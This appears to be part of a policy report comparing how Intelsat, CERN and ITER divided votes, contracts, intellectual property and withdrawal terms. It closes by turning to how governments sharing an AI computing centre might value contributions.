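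According to Petróczy's review, Strand and Rapkin (2005) found that a united European bloc could rival or surpass the United States in voting power at the IMF, but that the United States otherwise remained dominant in nearly every arrangement they tried. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) adds blocs to the Felsenthal index, a measure of voting power. In its results for the IMF, a higher voting threshold generally made countries' power more equal, but France and Britain gained power until the threshold reached 70%.

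Abstentions are another difficulty. *Voting Power* (2012) points out that the standard methods were designed for decisions in which everyone must vote yes or no. The simple index therefore cannot properly represent CERN's budget rule, which treats abstentions differently in its two counts.

The value of a blocking vote also depends on what happens after a decision is blocked. Under ITER's draft financial rules, if the council fails to adopt a budget on time, the project can still commit up to a quarter of the previous year's amount immediately and another twelfth for each month that passes. Blocking the budget would therefore keep spending near the previous year's level rather than shut the project down. This suits a member that wants to prevent an increase much better than one that wants a cut.

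The most common criticism is of the coin tosses, because governments have interests and their votes are neither random nor independent. In a 2004 article, "Standard voting power indexes don't work", Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the assumption of random voting against American and European election results and rejected it. Kirsch cites the article in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*. The electorates they studied are much larger than a council of seven governments, so the size of the error may differ for a council, but the assumption is no more realistic for governments than for voters.

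The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, is calculated by taking every possible order in which members could join a coalition one at a time and counting how often each member turns it into a winning coalition. According to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), the Banzhaf index rests on the assumption that each member's likelihood of voting yes is independent of the others', whereas the Shapley–Shubik index rests on the assumption that all members share the same likelihood, which varies from proposal to proposal. The two indices can give quite different results. If ITER's votes followed cost shares with a two-thirds threshold, Europe's Shapley–Shubik index would be 57% and its Banzhaf index 41%. Under the draft operation rules, the two are nearly equal, at 29% and 28%.

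Defenders of power indices reply that the indices are meant for comparing rules before anyone knows what the members will disagree about. A government joining a thirty-year project can't predict its partners' interests in year twenty, so ignoring today's interests may be an advantage. Some evidence also suggests that this simplification does little harm. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) describes a study by Napel and Widgrén that compared the traditional indices with a measure allowing for strategic behaviour and found that they approximated it well. The same review mentions other researchers who consider the indices inadequate when members are dividing a fixed sum, which is a real limitation for a project whose members will argue over contracts and access. The indices seem most useful for comparing two drafts of a treaty or finding a member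 whose votes can never change the outcome, and least useful for predicting who will win a particular dispute.

### Why most decisions never reach a vote

O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute over weighted and equal voting in international organisations, in which rich states demand more power because they contribute more and poor states appeal to the equality of sovereign states. Many organisations avoid the choice by requiring unanimity. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* explains this with a model in which nobody can force a sovereign country to carry out a decision it voted against, so members only adopt voting rules that each will have reason to obey.

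Some organizations write down a voting rule but try to reach consensus first. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that this results from bargaining between states that each want the voting rule that favours them. Powerful states would like weighted votes, while developing countries would like equal votes because they are in the majority. Each side fears the other's preferred rule, so consensus is a realistic second choice for both. Payton therefore expects any group that would lose a formal vote to press for consensus, whether it is made up of strong or weak states.

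The United Nations conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s is her clearest example of powerful states doing so. Developing countries made up well over two thirds of the participants and wanted decisions by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the countries of Western Europe would not negotiate on those terms, and a treaty without them would have achieved little. In 1974 the conference agreed not to vote on matters of substance until it had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Deciding that those efforts had been exhausted also required a two-thirds vote.

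Payton also collected the founding rules of international organisations created after 1943. Unanimity was required in 68 organisations, while 102 had some other voting rule. Of those 102, 18 also had a written consensus procedure, nine with weighted votes and nine with equal votes. Both CERN and Intelsat are on the list. A major power helped to found 78% of the organisations with a consensus procedure, compared with 59% of those without one. This fits the theory, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance, as it is significant only at the 0.12 level rather than the usual 0.05. The percentages also imply that all nine organisations combining weighted votes with consensus had a major power among their founders. Payton reads this combination as a concession to the weaker members, who had objected to unequal votes.

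It is harder to tell whether the formal votes influence what members agree by consensus. Payton thinks they do, because members know what will happen if the talks fail. At the IMF, where the largest shareholder can block any major change, she expects decisions made without a vote to differ rarely from what a vote would have produced. Consensus can change the outcome when powerful states would lose a formal vote, because it gives them time and privacy to offer other members something in return for their agreement. But consensus leaves no record of how members would have voted, and Payton's data cover only which organisations adopted the procedure, not how their members bargained.

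CERN's decision to wait for consensus on the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 is consistent with this account. Large payers lose a vote that counts states, and small payers lose a vote weighted by contribution, so both have a reason to prefer agreement without a vote.

Consensus also changes the effect of staying silent. It usually requires only that no member objects, so an undecided government lets a proposal through. In a formal vote under ITER's draft rules, the same government would help block it. The draft also lets the chair send members a written proposal between meetings. A member that does not answer within thirty days has consented, provided the council's secretary has confirmed that the member received the text. But if a decision needs unanimity, every member has to agree in writing.

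## Dividing use, contracts and knowledge

Voting power affects the council's decisions, but what a member gets out of the project depends mostly on other rules. Germany and Estonia each have one vote at CERN, but Estonian firms currently win more than a proportional share of its supply contracts and German firms win less. Physicists in both countries can read the same results. A country that never joined Intelsat had no votes there, but it could use the satellites at the same rates as the United States.

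Governments also want different things from a project. A government with a space industry may have joined Intelsat mainly for the contracts, while one with few telephone links abroad needed the satellites. The agreements have separate rules for use of the facility, contracts and knowledge, so a member can do well under one set and badly under another.

### Use of the facility

Intelsat sold its capacity. The interim agreement, as published by the UK Foreign Office, required the committee to give each ground station the capacity its users had requested, where feasible. The committee also had to consider the quotas of the members that the station served, which would have mattered mainly if capacity ran short. The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* required Intelsat to charge every applicant the same rate for a given type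 of service, whether or not the applicant's country was a member.

Members paid the same charges as outsiders, but their investment earned a return and gave them votes. In the earlier invented example, the member with 6% of the traffic got back $3.6 million of the $6.6 million it paid in charges. An outsider with the same traffic would have paid the same charges and received nothing back, but it would have had no money invested in satellites.

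CERN's convention has a formula for dividing costs but none for dividing time on the accelerators. Groups of physicists propose experiments, and scientific committees judge the proposals largely on merit. According to *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019), CERN's experiments involved more than 17,500 people from about 1,500 institutes worldwide, many of them in countries with no vote.

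These users do pay something. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* (2025) notes that the collaborations of institutes behind the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, finance most of the detector parts that CERN buys for them. The member states pay for the accelerator. A member with few particle physicists still pays according to its national income, so it may get much less use for its money than a non-member with several strong university groups.

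ITER will be a single machine with a common research programme. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* provides for leading researchers from all the parties to take part, and does not give each member its own share of experiment time. For fusion research, members share the scientific benefits equally. The director-general, however, must appoint staff on their qualifications while also spreading posts among the members "in relation to their contributions". Europe can therefore expect more staff than India but no more of the results. The machine is not yet running, so the members don't yet know how well they can agree on what it should do first.

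### Contracts and the idea of a fair return

A government often expects its companies' share of a project's contracts to match its own share of the cost. This principle is known as fair return, or *juste retour*. Intelsat used it to choose between equal bids, CERN uses it to correct imbalances after they appear, and ITER's members built it into the original division of work.

Under Intelsat's interim agreement, the committee and COMSAT were to buy the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable in quality, delivered price and punctuality, the two bodies had to try to spread the work among member countries in rough proportion to their quotas. They had to try to do the same with major subcontracts, as long as the main contractor remained fully responsible for the job.

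This did little to help European firms. They had to match the American bids before the quotas counted, and American companies had entered the field early and could draw on research by NASA, the American space agency. Even a perfect division by quota would have sent 61% of the work to the United States. Pelton (2025), a former Intelsat official, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that Intelsat bought satellites from American makers such as Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace from the late 1960s to the 1980s. Other members also objected that COMSAT preferred to do research in its own laboratories, and COMSAT contracted out more of this research only when they pressed it to.

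The permanent agreement removed the link between contracts and investment. Intelsat had to hold open international tenders and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If several bids were equally good, it had to choose the one that would "stimulate, in the interests of INTELSAT, world-wide competition", which could favour a European newcomer over an established American supplier. The board had to approve every contract above $500,000, and any governor could demand the information needed to judge a contract, so a country whose firm had lost could at least check the reasons.

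#### How CERN measures the return

CERN calculates a return coefficient for each state:

$$\text{return coefficient} = \frac{\text{state's share of CERN's spending on supplies}}{\text{state's share of contributions to CERN's budget}}$$

Both shares cover the previous four calendar years. A state that pays 4% of the contributions and whose factories receive 3% of the spending has a coefficient of 0.75. CERN leaves out utilities, goods from non-member countries, purchases with outside money and orders below 2,000 francs. It calculates a separate coefficient for long-term services on its site, such as cleaning and maintenance.

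For supplies, a state is "well balanced" at 1.0 or above and "poorly balanced" below that. For on-site services, the threshold is 0.4. An associate member also becomes well balanced once its firms have won as much as its ceiling allows. This table shows the classification for supplies from March 2026 to February 2027 in CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*. In the procurement report, 11 states are well balanced, one fewer than in this table.

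| Status | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| Well balanced | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Spain, Switzerland | Croatia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Turkey, Ukraine |
| Poorly balanced | Denmark, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia | Cyprus, India, Latvia |
| Poorly balanced and eligible for restricted tenders | Austria, Belgium, Greece, Israel, Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Sweden, United Kingdom | Brazil, Chile, Ireland |

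It is unsurprising that 24 of the 36 states are poorly balanced, because when one state's firms win more than its share, other states' firms must win less. The coefficients could all reach 1.0 only if the contracts matched the contributions exactly. Small states can also change category quickly. If CERN spent 200 million francs a year on the supplies it counts (an invented figure), Germany would need orders worth 41 million francs to reach 1.0, but Estonia would need only 340,000 francs' worth, which one small company could supply.

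#### How CERN favours poorly balanced states

CERN lets some losing bidders match the lowest price on supply contracts above 100,000 francs. Its *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) sets out the procedure. The table shows how it works with four invented bids from qualified firms.

| Where the goods come from | Bid in francs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| France (well balanced) | 1,000,000 | Wins only if Sweden and the UK both decline to match |
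| Sweden (poorly balanced) | 1,080,000 | Wins if it agrees to charge 1,000,000 |
| United Kingdom (poorly balanced) | 1,150,000 | Gets the same chance if Sweden declines |
| Poland (poorly balanced) | 1,250,000 | Gets no chance, because its bid is more than 20% above the lowest |

If the Swedish bid had been the lowest, it would have won immediately. The origin of the goods matters, not the company's nationality. A bid that combines goods from several countries counts as poorly balanced if at least 60% of its value comes from poorly balanced states. CERN can also split a contract among several bidders to spread the work.

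The procedure may raise prices over time, even though CERN pays a million francs in this example whichever firm wins. The French firm has less reason to bid low if a competitor can take the contract at the same price, and the Swedish firm has less reason to make its best offer first.

Restricted tenders, which CERN calls limited tendering, have a more visible drawback because only firms offering goods made in the 12 states with the lowest coefficients can compete. CERN previously reserved these tenders for states with coefficients below 0.4. CERN staff proposed the wider group to increase competition and to stop a "yo-yo effect", in which a state that climbed just above 0.4 would lose the advantage.

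Where it can, CERN splits a purchase into two contracts and runs an open tender alongside the restricted one. CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering* cap the extra it will pay for the more expensive contract at 20% for contracts up to 500,000 francs, 15% for those up to a million and 10% above that. For example, if the open tender produced a price of 400,000 francs, CERN could accept up to 480,000 from the restricted tender.

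Coefficients have risen among the states at the bottom. CERN (2018) listed seven states below 0.4, using figures for 2014 to 2017. By 2025 only Norway and Israel remained below that level. The tender rules are probably not the only cause, because five of the seven had become associate members only in 2016 or later and their firms had had little time to win contracts. The states at the top have changed less. Six of the eight that were well balanced in 2018 still are, including France and Switzerland, whose firms are close to the laboratory.

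ITER does not need such a coefficient for most of its work, because the allocation of components guarantees each member a return before bidding starts. Companies may still have to compete, but only with others from the same member.

### Inventions, data and know-how

Intelsat's interim agreement shared inventions more narrowly than Forethought suggests when it lists free access to all inventions and technical information among the benefits of joining. Contractors had to disclose what they invented under an Intelsat contract. Any member, or any company in a member's territory, could then use the invention without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and their control equipment. If a contractor built in one of its older inventions, the others could use it on "fair and reasonable terms" where they needed it for the new work. The disclosure rule excluded rockets, which had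 obvious military uses, and members did not pay for general rocket development.

From 1973 the free use also covered ground stations that worked with the system, which was valuable because members bought and owned those stations themselves. For any other purpose, a company could get a licence from the owner, normally the contractor, on fair and reasonable terms. A British firm could therefore use an American contractor's new antenna design free of charge in a bid to build the next Intelsat satellite, but would have to pay to use it in a British domestic satellite. A member with 0.05% of the investment had the same rights as the United States.

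CERN's convention requires it to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available, so the members get no advantage over anyone else. But the companies that build the equipment benefit, as ITER's suppliers do, because many CERN contracts call for new technology and close work with the laboratory's engineers in fields such as superconductivity and radiation-resistant materials.

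ITER must also publish its scientific results, after a reasonable delay that lets the owners apply for patents. The treaty's annex on intellectual property, which the US Department of Energy reproduces in one of its contracts, gives members more than the public gets. The annex distinguishes generated intellectual property, which a member, its contractor or ITER produces in the course of the project, from background intellectual property, which existed before the treaty took effect or was developed outside the project.

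Suppose that a Korean company makes part of the vacuum vessel. It already has a patent on a welding method and keeps the best machine settings secret. Both are background intellectual property. While making the part, it invents a new way to inspect the welds, which is generated intellectual property. If ITER needs all three to maintain the vessel, other members have these rights:

| What the Korean company has | A public fusion laboratory in India | An Indian company building commercial fusion plants |
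|---|---|---|
| New inspection method (generated) | Free licence | Right to a paid licence, on terms no worse than other customers get |
| Patented welding method | Free licence | Korea must make its best efforts to supply the component or license the method |
| Secret machine settings (confidential background) | Korea must make its best efforts to sell a licence or the component | The same best efforts as for the patented method |

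ITER itself can use the secret settings free of charge to build, run and repair the machine, but it must keep them confidential. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages Korea to share. The council must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing the inventions to companies in non-member countries.

A French laboratory would have the same rights to the Korean inventions as the Indian one, although Europe bears 45% of the construction cost and India 9%. The licences continue after a member withdraws or the treaty ends, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006). The rights could be less equal in practice, because the treaty does not require any member to transfer technology against its own export control laws. A government that classes a component as sensitive can therefore withhold it.

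The distinction also gives companies a reason to classify as much as possible as background or as a trade secret. Takano (2016), of ITER's legal office, explains in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* that agencies and contractors declare both kinds in a shared database, and that specialists from all the members have met every year since 2009 to discuss it. Members can ask for a licence only if they know that something exists, so the system depends on honest and prompt declarations. The drafters gave the most protection to unpublished know-how, which a competitor could use immediately. Members of a shared AI project might want similar protection for model weights.

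### What the rules cost and what they buy

Intelsat preferred the best bid, which let it buy from experienced manufacturers but led to complaints about American dominance. The other members stayed anyway, probably because they valued the service and the access to technology.

According to Forethought, developed countries eventually stopped supporting Intelsat, before its privatisation, partly because equal rates had reduced its income. Forethought explains that competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices there, and that the ban on price discrimination extended the cuts to poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. This benefited poor countries but left Intelsat with less income from the routes where it had few competitors.

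At CERN the extra price of restricted tenders is probably small. Under the guidelines, these tenders are expected to make up less than 15% of the value of all tenders. Even if CERN paid the full 20% premium on all of them, the extra cost would be about 2.5% of the total. Delay and paperwork may be a greater burden. In a presentation on its procurement rules, CERN (2024) acknowledged that the rules created extra work for its staff and the Finance Committee's delegates, that long procedures discouraged firms from bidding, and that a balanced return was still difficult to achieve.

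The council unanimously relaxed the rules in June 2024. CERN now needs a full tender only for purchases of at least 400,000 francs, and the Finance Committee's approval only for competitive contracts of at least 1.5 million. In 2025 this allowed CERN to handle 65 purchases through a simpler procedure that typically takes three months instead of nine. The members gave up some control over contracts to speed up purchasing, but kept the preference for poorly balanced states.

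They have a good reason to keep it while CERN looks for money for the Future Circular Collider. Germany and Britain, which could together block the Finance Committee's recommendation, are both poorly balanced. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) describes direct revenue from contracts as only a small part of the potential benefits, and suggests helping smaller firms to compete and member states to attract trained people back home. These wider benefits may well be larger, but they are harder for a minister to demonstrate in a budget debate than the return coefficient, which can simply be looked up.

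ITER's members chose the most certain return, but having seven buyers caused coordination problems and some of the project's delays. Equal access to knowledge was much easier to provide, since one more laboratory can use an invention without leaving less for the others. The main risk is that companies will keep their best methods out of the project. The protection for trade secrets reduces that risk by letting each member withhold some of what the others most want.

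## Providing for late payment, withdrawal and sale

A government can join a project in good faith and stop paying ten years later, after a recession or an election. The founding agreement has to specify what the other members can do about missed payments, what a member owes when it leaves, and who owns the facility. CERN can take away a debtor's vote, while ITER's treaty has no such penalty. Intelsat's members eventually sold the whole system.

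### Arrears at CERN

A CERN member loses its vote automatically once its unpaid contributions exceed the total due for the current year and the year before. Suppose a state must contribute 10 million francs a year and stops paying in 2027. At the end of 2028 it owes 20 million, which only equals the limit, so it keeps its vote until it fails to pay for 2029.

The vote returns as soon as the debt falls back to the limit. The state can ask for it back sooner if it shows that the missed payments were beyond its control and proposes a plan to settle them. Two thirds of all the members must agree, and the state keeps its vote only while it follows the plan. CERN's rules require the council to consider such a request at the start of a session, presumably so that the state can vote on the rest of the agenda if it succeeds.

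CERN's council can also expel a state that fails to meet its obligations, again by a vote of two thirds of all the members. The clause appears in the Dutch edition of the convention, *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*.

Spain tested these rules by falling behind on its contributions. By June 1994 it owed CERN 148 million francs for 1992 and 1993. CERN agreed to borrow the money from banks, with Spain as guarantor, and to repay it in equal instalments from 1996 to 1999. Spain would pay CERN the same amounts on the same dates, so CERN had its money at once. The settlement also included the temporary cut in Spain's contributions, which the council justified partly by the burden of the debt. In return, Spain promised to improve its own facilities for particle physics.

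The table shows estimates of what Spain had to pay, in millions of francs. They are based on illustrative figures for the normal contribution (74 million a year, half the debt) and for interest (5% from the start of 1995).

| Year | Reduction | Contribution | Loan instalment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 40% | 44.4 | – | 44.4 |
| 1995 | 30% | 51.8 | – | 51.8 |
| 1996 | 20% | 59.2 | 41.7 | 100.9 |
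| 1997 | 15% | 62.9 | 41.7 | 104.6 |
| 1998 | 10% | 66.6 | 41.7 | 108.3 |
| 1999 | None | 74.0 | 41.7 | 115.7 |

On these assumptions the reductions saved Spain about 85 million francs, more than half of what it owed. The other members had to cover this amount or accept a smaller budget. Spain paid less than its normal contribution for two years, then well above it for four.

Without the loans, the reduction would have put Spain over the debt limit for voting. The limit depended on Spain's contribution, so lowering the contribution for 1994 also lowered the limit, to roughly 118 million francs, well under the 148 million Spain owed. As it was, Spain voted for the Large Hadron Collider on the day the council announced the settlement.

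The other members had good reasons to be lenient. Spain had already left CERN once, in 1969, and suspending its vote would have brought in no money. The threat of losing a vote probably works best on a government that can pay but would rather spend the money on something else.

### Late money and late equipment at ITER

The United States fell short on funding almost as soon as ITER's treaty took effect. For the 2008 budget year, Congress at first provided $10.7 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for ITER, and the American project office had to postpone most of its work on components. The Senate's appropriations committee later proposed giving ITER nothing for 2016, and did so again for 2017. Congress provided $115 million of the $150 million requested for 2016 and $50 million of the $125 million requested for 2017. The United States could not legally have withdrawn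 when the committee made these proposals, because the treaty allowed no member to leave until October 2017.

A low appropriation postpones what a member owes under the treaty but does not cancel it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, the United States had contributed more than $2.9 billion by the end of 2023, adjusted for inflation, and expected to finish its hardware in December 2035. ITER hopes to begin research with deuterium that year.

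Late equipment is hard to identify from members' credit for contributions in kind, because members earn credit when they complete work and some components come later in the schedule. At the end of 2024 the United States had earned 110,427 units of credit, the lowest total of any member, according to the ITER Organization (2025). South Korea, with the same share of the construction cost, had earned 174,171, but the gap doesn't prove that the United States was in default. Cash receipts are just as hard to interpret. In 2024 the six members with equal shares paid between 24 million euros (Japan) and 61 million (the United States), and these differences can reflect the timing of payments or work that members have transferred to ITER.

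ITER's members can do little if one of them defaults. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* has no article that allows them to suspend a debtor's vote or expel the debtor. The two sides must first consult each other. If that fails, either side can ask the chair of the council to mediate at a meeting, which must start within 30 days and end within another 60. The mediator can only recommend a solution, and the dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. The members could add a penalty to the council's voting rules, but the decision would have to be unanimous, so the debtor would have to consent.

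Such weak enforcement is easier to defend when members contribute equipment rather than cash. If ITER expelled a member halfway through making a magnet, the others would have to finish the magnet themselves. ITER could cover a shortage of cash, by contrast, with a loan, as CERN did for Spain. But the ITER council can borrow only by unanimous decision, so the debtor would have to agree to that as well.

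### What a departing member owes and keeps

| | Intelsat, from 1973 | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest exit | Any time | Since 1961 | Since October 2017, but never for Europe |
| Exit takes effect | Three months after notice | At the end of the year after the notice | At the end of the year after the notice |
| Still owed | A share of commitments approved before the notice | Contributions up to the exit | The full share of construction, and of decommissioning if the member leaves during operation |
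| Returned to the member | The book value of its stake | Nothing | Nothing |

Intelsat's members could leave quickly because the organisation could pay out the value of each stake. The government in Taiwan, which then held China's membership, gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to a treaty record filed with Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024). The People's Republic joined in August 1977.

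A state that leaves CERN gives up any claim to the laboratory, however long it has been contributing. If the members dissolved CERN, the states that still belonged would share whatever was left after the debts, in proportion to everything they had paid since joining.

A member that leaves ITER during construction gains little, because it must still pay its share of the construction cost and saves only its later contributions to operation and decommissioning. If it leaves after operation begins, it must also pay its share of the decommissioning cost. A government with serious doubts therefore has a reason to leave just before operation begins, when the other members most need money to run the machine.

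The ITER Organization owns the plant, and the members hold no shares in it. France provides the land for free, under a deed that originally ran to October 2042, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). The members build up a fund while the machine runs, and France will receive it with the plant to pay for the dismantling.

A member that dislikes the terms of withdrawal can instead end its involvement by refusing to extend the ITER treaty. The treaty lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the machine down. Under the present schedule, ITER would start using full fusion fuel only in 2039, two years after that shutdown should begin. The members therefore have to extend the treaty, by at most ten years, and must agree to this unanimously by October 2036. By then the machine should have been doing research for about a year. Any member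 that wants lower costs, or concessions on something unrelated, could hold up the extension. The drafters allowed ten years for construction and probably did not expect this decision to come so soon after the machine started operating.

### Russia after 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN and ITER faced the same political pressure to cut ties. Russia had never been a member of CERN, only an observer without a vote, and its institutes worked there under a cooperation agreement that came up for renewal every five years. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and let the agreement end on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, and the remaining teams had to take over their work on the detectors. However, CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow that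 Russia largely funds.

Russia has remained a full member of ITER despite severe European sanctions. In November 2022 it shipped a ring-shaped magnet, nine metres in diameter, from St Petersburg. In 2024 it paid ITER 24.8 million euros in cash, slightly more than Japan, and earned credit for components worth about 6 million euros. A Russian auditor was among the seven who signed off ITER's accounts in April 2025.

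Legal status explains much of the difference. CERN could simply not renew an agreement, while ITER's treaty had no way to remove a member. But ITER also depended on Russia more than CERN did. CERN's accelerator was already running, and other institutes could look after the Russian parts of the detectors. ITER was still waiting for components that only Russia was making.

It is less clear what CERN could have done if Russia had been a member. The expulsion clause covers a state that fails to fulfil its obligations under the convention, and these concern contributions and cooperation in research. A government that paid on time could argue that the clause did not cover invading a neighbour. Drafters who want to allow a member's removal for conduct outside the project would have to write that into the agreement, and some governments would then refuse to sign.

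### How Intelsat became a company

Intelsat lost its near-monopoly gradually. Forethought describes competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The cables took the telephone traffic between fixed points, and Intelsat turned to other services, especially in regions without cables. Some of its largest investors had divided interests. British Telecom and France Télécom, for example, also owned part of the first transatlantic fibre cable.

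The rule that everyone paid the same rate made competition from cables more damaging. Suppose Intelsat rented out 60 circuits on routes with cables and 40 on routes without, at 100 each, for an income of 10,000. A cable company then offered circuits at 70. If Intelsat matched that price everywhere, its income would fall to 7,000. If it kept its price and lost the routes with cables, it would earn 4,000. Charging 70 on routes with cables and 100 on the others would bring in 8,200, but the treaty forbade it.

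The end of the Cold War removed the American government's main political reason for supporting Intelsat. American satellite companies such as PanAmSat, which had launched its first satellite in 1988, wanted Intelsat's privileges abolished. Intelsat paid no taxes and was largely immune from lawsuits. Many of the telephone monopolies that owned it could influence whether a competitor got permission to serve their countries.

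The members first responded by splitting off part of the fleet. In November 1998 Intelsat transferred five working satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company, and most of the shares went to Intelsat's investors. Intelsat's competitors doubted that a company with the same owners would compete very hard with its parent.

In October 1999 Intelsat's assembly agreed to turn the rest into a company as well. The following March, Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which instructed the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became an independent company by a deadline in 2001. The act cannot have prompted the members' decision, which came first, but Congress had been debating similar bills since 1998 and the members knew to expect such a law. The United States' power here came from the size of its market rather than from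 its votes.

On 18 July 2001 Intelsat, which then had 20 satellites and a board of 27 governors, transferred its satellites and customer contracts to a company registered in Bermuda. The members' investment shares became ordinary shares. Under the old rules, investors had bought and sold their stakes at book value, but now they could sell to anyone at whatever price they could get.

They did so within four years. Zeus Holdings, a company formed by four private investment groups, agreed in August 2004 to pay about $3 billion in cash and take on nearly $2 billion of debt, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat Shareholders Approve Proposed Acquisition by Zeus Holdings*. An investor with 2% of the shares received about $60 million, whereas a CERN member that had paid 2% of the budget over the same period would have had no shares to sell.

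Intelsat's new owners bought PanAmSat in 2006, largely with borrowed money. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020 with about $15 billion of debt. It emerged in February 2022, owned by its former creditors, who Intelsat later said had agreed on a deal that would let them turn their holdings into cash within five years. SES paid $3.1 billion for Intelsat's shares in July 2025. Including debt, the company was valued at $5.0 billion, about the same as in 2004, despite two decades of inflation and the purchase of its largest rival. SES had already bought New Skies in 2006, so it now owns both parts of the system that the governments divided in 1998.

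### A supervisor paid by the company it supervises

Poorer countries feared that a private company would drop unprofitable routes. The members therefore kept the treaty organisation, as ITSO, to hold the company to three duties: maintaining worldwide coverage, serving "lifeline" customers in countries that depend heavily on its satellites, and giving everyone access without discrimination. A public services agreement of 2001 sets out these duties. Conny Kullman signed it for both sides, as head of the treaty organisation and as chief executive of the new company.

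The company also pays ITSO's costs, and this turned out to be the weak point. The arrangement worked until July 2019, and ITSO had about $1.8 million a year. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026) recounts that Intelsat then cut the money drastically. ITSO began arbitration and used up the $500,000 that its members had set aside for disputes, but Intelsat's bankruptcy suspended the case. Some member states gave about $111,000 to keep it going, which ITSO has not yet repaid. In June 2025, ITSO had $20,626 in its operating account and $15 in the fund for disputes (ITSO, 2025).

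Intelsat had also stopped supplying some of the information it had promised. According to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025*, ITSO could not tell from what Intelsat provided in 2025 whether the company was meeting its obligations.

During the bankruptcy, Intelsat argued that it could cancel the public services agreement like an ordinary business contract. It never tried to, so no court decided the point. ITSO's *Análisis jurídico* (2026) answers that the agreement carries out a treaty, that the company had to accept it, and that ITSO received nothing of value in exchange. The last argument is hard to reconcile with ITSO's own annual report, which describes the company's performance of these duties as given in return for the satellites and orbital positions.

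Relations have improved under SES, which agreed in December 2025 to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year until mid-2028. The payment is slightly less than the budget the members had approved, is not adjusted for inflation, and includes nothing to refill the fund for disputes. Eighty-five of the 149 member states attended ITSO's assembly in the autumn of 2026.

ITSO's best protection may be the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat's members secured together. The United States and Britain license them to the company. Under an amendment of January 2017, other operators that accept the same public duties can receive them if the company goes bankrupt or stops using them. Losing them would harm the company far more than a complaint from ITSO, which has no money. But ITSO does not issue the licences, so it would need the American or British government to act.

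### Whether votes based on investment led to the sale

Intelsat's structure may have encouraged privatisation. Its members already held stakes in proportion to their investment, which the organisation revalued every year, so turning the stakes into shares required no argument about who owned what. Most members were telephone companies, and many of these were becoming private businesses themselves. The largest investors had the most votes on the board and also stood to gain the most from a sale.

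Competition is a rival explanation. An organisation that had to charge everyone the same price, and whose board had to approve every large contract, would have struggled against cables and private satellites under any voting rule.

Inmarsat, founded in 1979 to provide satellite communications for ships, and Eutelsat, the European regional system, also had investors whose stakes and votes were based on their use of the system. Inmarsat became a company in April 1999 and Eutelsat in July 2001, about two weeks before Intelsat. These changes provide a little more evidence, but they fit both explanations, because all three organisations had the same kind of stakes and faced private competitors.

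| Organisation | Members hold capital stakes | Commercial rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Yes | Yes | Company in 2001 |
| Inmarsat | Yes | Yes | Company in 1999 |
| Eutelsat | Yes | Yes | Company in 2001 |
| Arabsat | Yes | Yes | Still owned by governments |
| CERN | No | No | Still run by governments |
| ITER | No | No | Still run by governments |

The states of the Arab League founded Arabsat in 1976 with unequal shares of the capital. They have not sold it, despite decades of competition from private operators, so capital stakes and competition together are not enough to force a sale. The owners also have to want one, and Arab governments had reasons to keep control of a system that carries their television. Every organisation in the table has either both capital stakes and rivals or neither, so the table can't separate the effects of the two.

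The way Intelsat's members made the decision is also evidence against the claim about votes. Amending the treaty required a two-thirds vote in the assembly, where each state had one vote, and then ratification by most of the members. The largest investors could not have made the change through the board alone, so they had to persuade more than a hundred governments with little money in the system. That is probably why the company had to accept public duties. Competition seems to have created the pressure to sell, and the capital stakes made a sale easy. The weighting of votes on the board probably mattered much less than either.

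What the members kept afterwards varied. Inmarsat's treaty body, IMSO, oversees maritime distress communications and the long-range tracking of ships, according to IMSO's *2025 Financial Statements* (2026). Both tasks are tied to an international convention on safety at sea, which gives IMSO's work a legal basis outside any agreement with one company. Eutelsat also has a treaty body. IMSO reported that the heads of the three treaty bodies met in December 2025 and noted that their organisations differ in their funding and in their powers to enforce their treaties.

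A government can also pay to partly reverse a sale. Eutelsat needed capital to build up its low-orbit satellites, which European governments wanted as an alternative to American ones. In 2025 France invested several hundred million euros and became the largest shareholder, with just under 30%.

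## Valuing contributions to a shared AI computing project

ITER's members could fix the value of a magnet in 2006 because the magnet would do the same job whenever it arrived. AI chips lose value every year as better ones appear, so governments that shared a data centre would have to decide how long an old contribution should count towards a member's votes.

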